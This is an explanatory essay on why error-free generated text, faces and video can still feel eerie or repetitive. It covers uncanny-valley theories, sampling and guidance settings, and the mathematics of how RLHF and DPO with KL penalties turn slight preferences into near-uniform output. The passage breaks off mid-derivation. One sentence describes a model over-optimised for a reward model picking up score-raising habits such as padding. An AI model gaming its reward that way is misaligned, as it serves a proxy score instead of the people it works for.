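# Why generated text, faces and video can be free of errors and still seem wrong, and what that shows about training objectives

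## What the puzzle is, and how generative models are trained

Generative models are computer programs that produce new text, pictures or video after training on very large collections of existing examples. Early systems made obvious errors, called artifacts, such as hands with six fingers, a cup that vanished between two frames of a film, or paragraphs that drifted off topic halfway through. Newer systems make far fewer, and much of their output has none. Yet some people still recognise the output as generated, feel uneasy about it, or complain that it is all alike. Others notice nothing, and quite a few prefer it to human work. The puzzle is what the first group is reacting to, and whether the reaction has anything to do with the goals that developers set in training.

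In Franz Kafka's very short story *Give It Up*, a man on his way to the station in an unfamiliar town asks a policeman for directions, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave the first part of the story to GPT-4, a model that OpenAI released in 2023, and collected 100 continuations. In one of them, the policeman tips his cap and sends the man straight on, then second left, past the old library. This continuation has nothing wrong with it and fits the scene, and a reader who saw only this one might even like the library. But in 50 of the 100 continuations the policeman recommends the second left, in 18 the second right, and in 16 there is a bakery on the way. None of the 100 resembles Kafka's ending. Xu and colleagues call it deflating to read on, because a detail that looks inventive the first time looks mechanical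 after ten more outputs.

Models newer than GPT-4 do the same kind of thing. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four smaller current models for a story, 20,000 times in all, and about half the stories had a lighthouse. In one, by Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a keeper named Elias tends a captured nebula in an obsidian tower. It is competent fantasy, and many of the other lighthouse stories presumably are too.

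### Four different complaints

Someone who says that generated work "feels off" could mean any of several things, and researchers measure each differently. The work may be detectable, meaning that people can tell better than chance that a machine made it, which experimenters measure with a guessing task. It may be uncanny, causing unease because it is nearly but not quite what it appears to be. Researchers usually measure this by asking people to rate how well words like "eerie" or "creepy" describe it. People may judge the work to be worse, which is measured with a quality score or a choice between two works, preferably by judges who do not know which work is machine-made. Or it may be too much like other outputs, which can be measured only by comparing several of them.

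Machine writing can be hard to detect and well liked, yet still be open to criticism on taste, the standards people use in judging quality. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) cites recent studies in which raters could not tell machine writing from human writing in creative or persuasive contexts, and often preferred the machine's. In one poetry experiment it discusses, readers tended to assume that the poems they liked were by humans, and they liked the machine's poems because these were more straightforward. The paper still objects to such work because it pleases by being easy. A preference score cannot settle that objection, because the objection is about taste.

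Eeriness is also separate from dislike. 观察者网's *AI脸让人生理性厌恶？* ("Do AI faces cause physical revulsion?", July 2026), a Chinese commentary, discusses a wave of online complaints about generated actors in short serial dramas. The actors' high crowns, large eyes, narrow noses and pale skin each match current internet taste, but together they make some viewers' skin crawl. This is an opinion piece about people who chose to complain, so it doesn't show how common the reaction is, but it does show that the same face can be both attractive and unsettling.

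A reaction can also change while the work stays the same. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), some readers who had found a text compelling said that it lost its warmth once they learned of the AI's part in it. The text lacked authenticity, the property of really coming from the maker or event that a work appears to come from, and readers could not have discovered this by inspecting the words.

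### Mori's valley

The best-known idea about eeriness comes from robotics. In 1970 Masahiro Mori, then a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, published a short essay about it in an obscure Japanese journal. An authorised English version appeared as Mori (2012), *The Uncanny Valley*. Mori's phrase was *bukimi no tani*, and Kageki (2012), in *An Uncanny Mind*, traces the English phrase to a 1978 book on robots by Jasia Reichardt.

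The essay's graph plots the affinity people feel for a thing against how humanlike it is. An industrial robot sits near the origin, and a toy robot with a face and two legs is halfway up the first hill. Close to full human likeness, the curve drops below zero, then climbs to a second, higher peak, where healthy people are. The drop is the valley, and Mori placed a realistic prosthetic hand near the bottom of it.

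Mori's prosthetic hand is nearly an object without artifacts. It has wrinkles, veins, fingernails and sometimes fingerprints, and at a glance people cannot tell it from a real one. It feels eerie when they find out that it is artificial, for instance when they shake it and notice the cold and the limp grip. The example therefore mixes two causes of the eerie feeling, one sensation that contradicts the others and the knowledge of what the thing is. Later experimenters had to separate the two.

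Mori also thought that movement makes the hills higher and the valley deeper. At the 1970 World Exposition in Osaka, engineers showed a robot with 29 pairs of artificial muscles in its face. It could smile convincingly, but at half speed the smile turned creepy. This matters for video because each frame of the slow smile might pass as a good photograph. Mori guessed that the creepy feeling comes from an instinct for self-preservation that keeps us away from corpses and other nearby dangers, but he admitted that he hadn't thought about it deeply.

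All this was a design guideline supported by anecdotes, and Mori advised designers to aim for the first hill rather than the second. *No Place for Robots*, a critical rereading of the Japanese essay, objects that later writers treated the hypothesis almost as a natural law. The evidence for the literal curve is patchy. Kätsyri, Förger and colleagues (2015), in *A review of empirical evidence on different uncanny valley hypotheses*, found the dip in only one of the eight studies that could test for it, while in seven of nine studies affinity simply rose with likeness. Diel and MacDorman (2021), in *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, reported that more than two thirds of studies find an uncanny effect. The two counts conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier review was testing whether *every* route from artificial to human crosses a valley, and the effect could easily exist on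 some routes but not others.

### What the explanations predict when nothing is visibly wrong

Researchers have proposed at least nine kinds of theory about the cause. Most of the debate relevant to generated media is about perceptual mismatch, category uncertainty and the attribution of a mind. These explanations lead to different predictions about work without artifacts.

The perceptual mismatch explanation is that unease comes from features at different levels of realism, such as plainly artificial eyes in an otherwise human face. On this view, consistency matters more than realism. A drawing whose parts are all equally realistic should bother nobody, and a generated face whose features are all equally lifelike should be as comfortable to look at as a photograph. Any remaining unease would have to come from a mismatch that no single feature shows, such as wrong movement in a face that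 looks perfect when still. The commentary on Chinese dramas uses this idea, citing a Beijing science centre for the view that models get the static features right but miss the small changes of the pupils and the joint contraction of the facial muscles. Kätsyri and colleagues found good support for perceptual mismatch, better than for any other explanation they reviewed.

"No visible error" can also be ambiguous, because a face could pass a feature-by-feature check and still have slightly wrong spacing that viewers feel but cannot name. People perceive a face partly as a whole pattern of distances, and Diel and MacDorman cite experiments in which a distortion of the same size looked eerier in a more realistic face. If this is right, viewers tolerate less distortion as models generate more realistic faces.

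The category uncertainty theory attributes the unease to doubt about whether something is a person or a thing, real or unreal. The unease should therefore peak where people are slowest to decide and most divided. Obviously synthetic video should cause none, and neither should synthetic video that everyone confidently mistakes for real. A label should help, since it ends the doubt. This explanation has fared poorly. Skeletons are eerie but easy to classify. When Diel and MacDorman compared theories on the same 136 participants, category uncertainty predicted three of the nine effects they found, while the theory about whole patterns predicted eight. They warn that such scores depend partly on which hypotheses one counts, and they used only still images.

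Another explanation, which Gray and Wegner (2012) proposed in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, is that humanlike machines disturb people because they seem able to feel, and people expect machines not to. Seeming able to plan and exercise self-control, which they call agency, does not have this effect. In one experiment, 45 people only read about an imaginary supercomputer and rated their unease on a five-point scale. The ordinary version scored 1.22, a version that could plan and act for itself 1.36, and a version that could feel hunger and fear 3.27. The sample was small and the computer fictional, but this is the only one of these explanations that applies easily to prose. It predicts that generated assembly instructions will unsettle nobody, while a generated letter of condolence might, however well written. It also predicts that labelling the letter as machine-generated will increase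 the unease, because the reader then knows that the feeling in it belongs to a machine. Category uncertainty predicts that the label will reduce the unease, while mismatch predicts little change, since the features stay the same.

Researchers disagree about how far mind attribution explains the uncanny valley. According to *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026), MacDorman's 2024 reanalysis of many earlier experiments found that appearance often matters more, and that describing a machine as able to feel had a negligible effect once people could also see it. They report that MacDorman also allowed that perceived minds remain important for AI without a body, such as a chatbot. In their own experiment, a scripted AI counsellor talked about its feelings to 193 students. When the counsellor looked like a machine, a little disclosure made the students feel closer to it, but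 a lot undid the gain. When it looked human, students generally responded well to deeper disclosure. The experiment measured closeness and trust, so it bears on eeriness only indirectly. The link is looser still in *When AI feels more human*, an interview study in which ChatGPT users found its coherent Turkish replies cold. The study offers the uncanny valley only as an analogy for that reaction.

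None of these theories explains the second left or the lighthouses, because they all describe a person looking at one face or reading one text. The obvious place to look for the cause of the sameness is how developers make the models.

### How developers train the models

A text model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this an enormous number of times produces a base model. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true token, and the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If half of all writers would continue a passage one way and one in a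 hundred would continue it as Kafka did, the ideal base model gives Kafka's continuation a probability of one in a hundred.

Most image and video models learn by diffusion. The software adds a random amount of visual noise to a training image and trains a network to estimate what was added. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by a text description, until an image is left. Video models work in much the same way, but remove noise from many frames together to keep them consistent. Here too, the aim of training is to match the full distribution of the data, so different starting noise should produce different pictures, roughly as varied as the real pictures that fit the description.

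Base models are awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continuing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, executive orders and facts about the calendar, much as a web page might. Tülu 3, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Developers call this further training post-training, and it usually has several stages.

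In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model keeps predicting the next token, but only on chosen examples of questions with good answers. Preference tuning uses comparisons instead. People, or often another AI model, see two or more answers to the same request and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a separate network that gives any single answer a numerical score for quality. The main model then writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but skips the reward model. It trains the main model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Developers also use versions of SFT and preference tuning on image generators, where the pairs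 are pictures instead of answers.

Lambert describes preference tuning as largely about style, and as the stage that produces the warm and engaging manner people now expect from assistants. But the reward model is at best a stand-in for what people want, and a model optimised too hard for its score picks up habits that happen to raise it, such as padding its answers. To limit this, developers usually include a KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from the one they started with.

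The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests. Developers spend a growing share of their computing on it. A short story has no such check, so the training signal for fiction, as for pictures, still comes from human preferences or a model of them.

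Researchers disagree about how much post-training changes a model. The paper *LIMA*, which Lambert quotes, argues that a model learns nearly all it knows before post-training, and that post-training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. Lambert thinks this badly understates what reinforcement learning now does for reasoning. Even if *LIMA* is right, post-training may help explain why generated stories are so similar, because teaching a model to use one subdistribution means leaving out the rest of the distribution.

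### One output and many

A labeller who compares two endings for Kafka's story can decide which is better, but sees only those two and so cannot know that a detail such as the second left has already appeared in 49 others. A reward model trained on these choices has the same limit, because it scores one answer at a time.

Suppose a reward model gives 8 points to one story about a lighthouse and 7.9 to each of a thousand stories about other things. A generator that writes only the lighthouse story averages 8, while one that writes all 1,001 equally often averages just over 7.9. The average score therefore favors repetition, though no reader would notice the difference in quality between any two of the stories. It can't measure diversity, because each story is scored separately and diversity is a property of the whole collection. The KL penalty counteracts the pressure to repeat, but how much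 depends on the details. When a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many acceptable answers, the result is usually called mode collapse.

The difference also affects what readers can know. If each story has an even chance of containing a lighthouse, someone who reads one story learns nothing about the pattern, but someone who reads ten has about a 99% chance of finding lighthouses in at least two. Xu and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the contradictory findings on machine creativity, since the same text can seem novel to someone who has seen few outputs and banal to someone who has seen many. Both are reporting accurately. Xu and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine the whole distribution of outputs for a prompt instead of each output separately.

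Doing so is harder than counting repeated words. The continuations phrase the policeman's directions in many ways, so a set of them can vary in wording (lexical diversity) while hardly varying in what happens (semantic diversity). All of the Kafka continuations would pass a common test of novelty, which checks whether the model copied the text from its training data. It is also unclear what to compare a model with. A hundred answers to a question about a capital city ought to agree, and a novelist who had to write a hundred endings to the same story would probably repeat some details, such as a bakery, too. A single writer is the natural comparison for judging how inventive the model is, but judging what millions of readers get when they all ask the same model for a story requires a comparison with a hundred different writers.

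## Why the most probable output is not a realistic one

A trained model only supplies probabilities, so developers need a rule for choosing an actual story or picture. The obvious rule, taking the most probable output, works for questions with one right answer, but on open-ended tasks it tends to produce results that look nothing like the training data. This has more to do with probability than with any fault in the model.

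### Coins and grey squares

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. That sequence is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But only one sequence is all heads, while more than 10²⁸ have exactly 60 heads. About 97% of runs have between 50 and 70 heads, and a run of 100 heads is so unlikely that it will almost certainly never be seen.

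Information theorists call the sequences that do turn up the typical set. The surprise of a sequence x is −log₂ P(x), measured in bits, and the average surprise is the entropy of the distribution. A sequence is typical if its surprise is close to the entropy. For this coin, the entropy of 100 tosses is about 97 bits. Any sequence with 60 heads also has a surprise of about 97 bits. The all-heads sequence has a surprise of only 74 bits, so it is too predictable to be typical.

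Suppose that each pixel's brightness in a picture comes independently from a bell curve centred on mid-grey (a high-dimensional Gaussian). The most probable picture is a blank grey square, but pictures drawn from this distribution look like television static. If the picture is 256 by 256 pixels and brightness is measured in standard deviations, a sample's distance from the grey square is almost always within 3 of 256. The samples therefore form a thin shell around the grey square, with practically none near it.

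Real image models behave in much the same way. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards the images with the highest probability density under the model. The results were blurry or looked like cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and likelihood rose almost in step as the image's compressed file size fell. Ordinary sampling never produced these blurry or cartoon-like images.

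Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, compared human web text with passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. Human text had a perplexity of 12.4. Text from beam search, a method that searches for a highly probable continuation, had a perplexity of 1.5, and one example repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that human text is not the most probable text because people avoid stating the obvious. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) introduced a method based on a related hypothesis, that each word in natural-sounding text carries about as much information as one would expect at that point. The method may therefore skip even the most likely word if that word is too predictable.

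### What would count as realistic

Theis (2024) argues in *What makes an image realistic?* that asking for typical outputs instead of probable ones isn't enough either. Theis calls an image realistic if it is a plausible sample from the process that supposedly produced it. With a fair coin, every sequence of ten tosses has the same probability, so the typical set contains all of them, including ten heads in a row. For the static, typicality constrains little more than the overall contrast, so a photograph with its contrast adjusted would pass as typical static.

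Both tests assume that x came from the distribution P and then ask how ordinary x is, but whether it came from P is exactly what a sceptical viewer wants to know. Theis therefore proposes a score that compares P with every other explanation that a computer program could express:

U(x) = −log₂ P(x) − K(x)

Here K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, and a high score means x is unrealistic. For 100 tosses of a fair coin, the first term is always 100. A typical sequence of tosses has no description much shorter than itself, so K is also about 100 and the score is near zero. A program that prints heads 100 times might take 20 bits, so that sequence would score 80, and a viewer should suspect that something other than a fair coin produced it. Theis calls this score a universal critic. No program can compute K exactly, so the score has to be approximated, for instance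 by replacing K with the size of a compressed file.

The critic is most relevant to flawless generated work when it sees several outputs. Suppose a generator always returns the same excellent photograph. After one picture, the critic has no reason to prefer the rival explanation, a machine that stores this exact photograph, because describing that machine takes about as many bits as describing the photograph. After 50 identical pictures, the machine still needs describing only once, so its description takes a fiftieth as many bits per picture, and the critic strongly prefers that explanation. A reader who meets the bakery in a third version of the Kafka story is in a similar position. Theis offers this as a better model of human observers than a score for isolated images, but tested none of it on people, and an ideal critic would also catch regularities that no human would notice.

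*The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025) applies this demanding sense of realism to compression. It finds that satisfying every computable critic is "essentially free" for a standard scheme that draws its candidate reconstructions at random from the source distribution. Random draws from the right distribution are almost automatically realistic, but several common generation settings reduce realism by pushing the draws towards the most probable outputs.

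### How generation settings sharpen a distribution

Suppose a language model has to continue the sentence "She had worked for years at the", and only six words have any probability of coming next. The table shows the model's original probabilities and how three common settings change them.

| Next word | Model's probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
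| lighthouse | 40% | 56.3% | 47.1% | 42.1% |
| bakery | 30% | 31.7% | 35.3% | 31.6% |
| harbour | 15% | 7.9% | 17.6% | 15.8% |
| quarry | 10% | 3.5% | 0 | 10.5% |
| tannery | 4% | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 1% | 0.04% | 0 | 0 |

Temperature t raises each probability to the power 1/t and rescales the results to add up to 100%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, so the lighthouse goes from 10 times as likely as the tannery to 100 times as likely. At temperatures near zero, the lighthouse is practically the only output left. The 60% coin would land heads 69% of the time at a temperature of 0.5. No single toss would look wrong, but the original coin gives 69 or more heads in about 4% of runs of 100 tosses.

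Truncated sampling excludes the unlikely words. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely words. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to at least p, so the number of words kept changes with the context. The last row shows why truncation is needed. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of improbable tokens, many of them mistakes, and over a long passage plain sampling will eventually pick a bad one. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every token kept is one that could really occur. But the threshold can't distinguish "Tuesday", an error, from "tannery", which is merely unusual. In this example, the settings that remove the error also remove the least expected good answer.

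Image and video models use classifier-free guidance. At each step of removing noise, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the user's description and once without it. The software then pushes the first prediction further away from the second:

guided prediction = (1 + s) × prediction with description − s × prediction without

The guidance scale s sets the strength of the update. Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* that this update points towards a sharpened distribution, in which a picture's probability is proportional to p(picture | description)^(1+s) / p(picture)^s.

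Suppose a model asked for a lighthouse produces a white tower on a cliff 60% of the time, a tower in fog 30% of the time and the spiral staircase inside 10% of the time. Among pictures of all kinds, each sort of tower makes up 0.1% and spiral staircases 0.2%, since most spiral staircases are in other buildings. Guidance with s = 1 changes the shares to 79%, 20% and 1%. It nearly eliminates the staircase, though that was a good answer, because a picture of a spiral staircase is weak evidence that anyone asked for a lighthouse. Actual samplers follow the sharpened distribution only approximately, but *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) describes the loss of rarer kinds of picture as systematic.

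Developers accept this because unguided models follow instructions badly. In *Revisiting Classifier-Free Guidance Methods in Latent Diffusion Models*, Sergievskii, Turevich and Kastryulin (2026) ran two open image models with and without guidance on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects appear in the requested arrangement. Guidance raised the score of FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base from 0.35 to 0.79 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.37 to 0.66. None of the eight alternatives they tried was consistently better. Their tests covered how well pictures matched requests, but no human judges rated how natural the pictures looked.

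To match a description better, guided pictures must move away from the model's own distribution for that description. Metzer and colleagues worked out the minimum distance and proved that at strength s, one more unit of match requires at least s more units of distance. A little guidance therefore adds almost no distance, but each further increase in match requires more added distance than the last. Ordinary guidance did not achieve this minimum on the models they tested. They measure naturalness by distance from what the model learned, though, which may not be what viewers object to.

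Some of the lost variety seems avoidable. *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself* (2024) argues that classifier-free guidance couples better image quality with less variation. Its alternative steers generation away from what a weaker model of the same distribution would produce, which should preserve more of the variation. *Don't Settle at the Mode!* (2026) changes how FLUX.1-dev, another image model, samples, and reports more varied layouts and colours with only a marginal change in how well the pictures fit the text.

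The evidence for video is more mixed. *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that current generators often produce similar videos for the same request, and that users try many random starts and guidance settings to get something different. But in *Frozen by the Mean* (2026), stronger guidance could add motion, at the risk of altering the colours and saturation. Strong guidance is therefore not a good explanation for every stiff-looking clip.

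### Low error and smoothness

Averaging can also produce an output that resembles nothing real. Suppose a pixel in a blurred photograph is equally likely to show a dark hair (brightness 0) or the white wall behind it (brightness 1). A guess of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 in either case. A random guess of 0 or 1 has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. The grey guess halves the average error, even though the pixel is certainly not grey. A program that guesses this way across a whole head of hair produces a smooth patch without strands.

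Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that the problem arises with every measure of error, not only squared error. Beyond some point, an image-restoration program can lower its average error only by making its outputs easier to tell from real images. This trade-off is steepest when the error is already low, where reducing it slightly further makes the outputs much less realistic. It tends to be milder for measures that capture similarity of content. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) concludes from this that a better measure of error will not remove artifacts entirely unless the compressed file holds enough information to reproduce the original perfectly. Compression theorists now treat file size as a third quantity in the same trade-off, as *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes.

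Diffusion models also learn by minimising an average squared error, so it is a little surprising that their pictures are sharp. The network's ideal estimate of the clean picture is the average of all the clean pictures that could lie under the noise, and early on this average is a blur. But the sampler takes only a small step towards the blur before the network makes a new estimate. With each step fewer pictures remain possible, until the network is averaging pictures that are nearly identical, so the result is sharp. Average-looking faces, where they occur, may therefore need another explanation.

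A model with a low training error can still produce faults that viewers would notice. *MoGAN* (2025) reports that video models can reach a low error and yet generate unrealistic motion, because the error measures how well they reconstruct pixels and includes nothing specifically about motion.

### Plain sampling as a test

If sharpening were the only cause of repetitive output, a model sampled at temperature 1, with no unlikely words excluded, should produce text as varied as its training data. Base models sampled this way do produce varied text, but it is too unpredictable rather than too bland. In the GPT-2 experiments, such text had a perplexity of 22.7, nearly twice that of human text, and one passage about stranded whales mentioned an "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird.

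Larger models have the same weakness. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) studied base models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and had them continue Wikipedia articles, stories and computer programs. They compared the entropy of the models' text with the average surprise of human text under the same models. The two should match, but the models' entropy was too high and rose as the text went on. One odd token becomes part of the context for the next, so errors accumulate. For articles and stories, bigger models were hardly better. At the rate of improvement that Cao and colleagues consider representative, reducing the mismatch tenfold would take ten billion times as much data.

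Sharpening therefore partly corrects a real fault, and mild sharpening need not make outputs alike. With nucleus sampling at p = 0.95, GPT-2's passages overlapped with one another about as much as human passages did (0.32 versus 0.31 on a standard score). Stronger sharpening, which sampled from only the 40 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.7, raised the overlap to 0.44 and left 9% of passages stuck in a loop.

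Cao and colleagues also measured instruction-tuned versions of the models, which had been trained further to follow requests. This training had much the same effect as lowering the temperature, reducing the entropy and making human text less probable under the model. In the largest models, the entropy ended up too *low*. A user who turned off every sharpening setting would still be sampling from this narrower distribution, because the training changed the model's probabilities themselves. The comparison does not identify which part of the training is responsible. Candidates include the example answers and any preference for the familiar among the people who compared outputs.

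## The mathematics of how preference tuning narrows output

The usual training objective for preference tuning has an exact solution, which partly explains how far tuning changes a model's probabilities. In that solution, a slight preference among the people who compared answers can become a near-certainty in the model.

### Why an average score favours repetition

Write π(y) for the probability that a model gives the answer y to some request, and r(y) for the reward model's score for that answer. The simplest training objective is the average score:

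J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y)

The sum is the average score over every possible answer, weighted by how likely the model is to give each one. An average can't be higher than its highest term, so a model maximizes it by always giving the best-scoring answer.

Better scores would not prevent this narrowing. Suppose a developer wants a model to use two endings for a story equally often. Its average score would be halfway between the scores of a model that always writes ending A and one that always writes ending B, so it could never outscore both. The most the developer can do is score the endings equally, and then the even mixture only ties with those two models and with one that writes A 99% of the time.

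Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call the result distribution collapse and distinguish it from the familiar problem of faulty rewards. Even if r captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible answer, the optimum would still be to repeat the best one. They list experiments in translation, summarisation, story generation and programming in which training for reward alone made outputs less fluent and less varied. They also consider the objection that someone who asks for a summary may want only the best one. They reply that a spread of probabilities shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often poor anyway.

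### The KL penalty and its exact solution

The usual remedy is the KL penalty. Write π₀ for the reference model, normally the model as it was before preference tuning. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities:

KL(π, π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The full objective is then

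J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π, π₀)

where β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify each unit of distance. To find the best π, put everything under one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β))]

This looks like another KL divergence, except that the quantities π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Call their total Z and divide by it, which gives a proper distribution:

**π\*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z**

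The objective becomes β log Z − β KL(π, π\*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π\*. So the unique best solution is π\*, which is the reference probability multiplied by the exponential of the reward over β, then normalised.

The derivation holds whether y is a sentence or a picture. *DreOPD* (2026) gives the same proof for flow-matching models, which are closely related to diffusion models, and *GARDO* (2025) applies the formula to image diffusion. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same optimum. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, in which the reference is the prior belief and the reward supplies the evidence.

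Z disappears when one compares two answers:

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / β)

Tuning therefore multiplies the relative probability of two outputs by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. In the earlier example, one lighthouse story scores 8 and a thousand other stories score 7.9. Suppose the reference model assigns equal probability to all 1,001. With β = 0.1, the lighthouse story becomes 2.7 times as likely as each of the others and makes up 0.27% of the output, so variety survives almost intact. With the same scores and β = 0.01, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely as each of the others and makes up 96% of the output.

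Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. The reward model's errors also enter the exponent. *GARDO* points out that if the reward model ranks the worse of two equally familiar pictures higher, the optimum favours the worse picture.

### How a small majority takes over

The scale of the rewards comes from the comparisons. Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that a person prefers A to B equal exp(r(A) − r(B)). If 60% of people choose A, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and a well-fitted reward model scores A higher by log 1.5, about 0.41. Putting this gap into the formula gives

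odds of A in the tuned model = odds of A in the reference × 1.5^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) derive this result in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* and report that developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which puts the exponent between 10 and 100. If 60% of people prefer A, the reference is even and β is 0.1, the odds of A are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so A makes up 98% of the output. The table gives A's share of the output for other majorities, also with an even reference.

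| People who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 55% | 55% | 88.1% | over 99.9999% |
| 60% | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Under their formula for more than two options, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each answer equal probability, the tuned model would choose the minimum wage 99.996% of the time. Someone who asked it once would get a reasonable answer that most respondents chose, but could not tell from it that almost half preferred something else.

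Amplifying the majority is sometimes right. If 60% of labellers pick the correct solution to an equation and 40% make a mistake, a model that gives the correct solution 98% of the time is better than one that copies the labellers' error rate. Slocum and colleagues accept this. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in the public set of comparisons they trained on, and they attribute much of this to random error. But careless mistakes and differences of taste both reach the reward model as percentages, and training amplifies the majority in both cases.

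Slocum and colleagues use a pair of synonyms as their example for style. Someone with no strong preference between two words will choose each about half the time, so the words should get similar rewards. Yet they expect the tuned model to use one of them nearly always. The table shows when this follows. An exactly even split stays even, since 1 to any power is 1. But exact ties must be rare, and a 51% preference for one word is enough at β = 0.01, though at β = 0.1 it produces only a 60% share. The calculation also assumes that the reward model learns such a small difference accurately, although labellers compare whole answers, which seldom differ by only a single word. Slocum and colleagues connect the effect to the sudden rise in academic papers' use of words that ChatGPT favours. That rise fits the theory, but the model could also have picked up the words earlier in training.

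### Separating variety from familiarity

Slocum and colleagues trace the problem to the KL penalty, which combines two quantities:

KL(π, π₀) = cross-entropy of π and π₀ − entropy of π

The cross-entropy is the average surprise of the model's answers under the reference, so penalising it keeps answers familiar. The entropy measures how spread out the model's answers are, so subtracting it from the penalty rewards variety. The standard objective gives both terms the weight β, so a developer who lowers β to give the labellers' preferences more influence also lowers the reward for variety.

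Their alternative, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, λ. When a proportion p of people prefer an answer, its probability at the optimum is proportional to

π₀^(β/λ) × p^(1/λ)

Setting λ equal to β recovers the standard result. With λ = 1 and an even reference, an answer preferred 60% of the time makes up 60% of the output, however small β is. The ratio λ/β acts as a temperature for whole answers, whereas ordinary temperature acts on one token at a time. Raising λ/β makes the answers' probabilities more equal without changing their order.

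Slocum and colleagues showed the practical difference by asking Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. After DPO, both printed examples are about a doctor called Amelia looking after her father. Sampled at a temperature of 1.4, the same model wrote about an Amari and another Amelia, and the Amelia story broke down into fragments of computer code. The model trained with the researchers' method wrote about an Alanna and an Emma Hughes, though the second story is a little muddled.

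They then compared the methods on 500 requests with 16 answers each, using three measures of variety and three of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than DPO with raised temperature in all nine pairings of these measures, and beat every other sampling method in six. Quality still fell as variety rose, and the most useful settings lay between the standard objective and λ = 1. All the scores came from software, so the results don't show whether human readers would notice or value the added variety.

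On school mathematics problems that the model rarely solved, the new method beat DPO by 10% when each had 128 attempts, but DPO did best on easy and medium problems. A wider spread of answers helps when the approach the model uses most often is wrong, but wastes attempts when that approach is right.

### How a taste for the familiar narrows output

The majority effect doesn't predict which answers people will prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people lean towards the more typical one. They cite research in psychology which finds that people like things more after repeated exposure, and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. They call the tendency typicality bias and write the reward as

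r(y) = true quality of y + α log π₀(y) + noise

The log of the reference probability stands in for typicality, because a model trained on a huge amount of text gives high probability to typical text. The weight α measures how much labellers favour typicality when true quality is equal. In the formula for the optimum, the exponential of (α/β) log π₀ is just π₀ to the power α/β, which combines with the π₀ already there:

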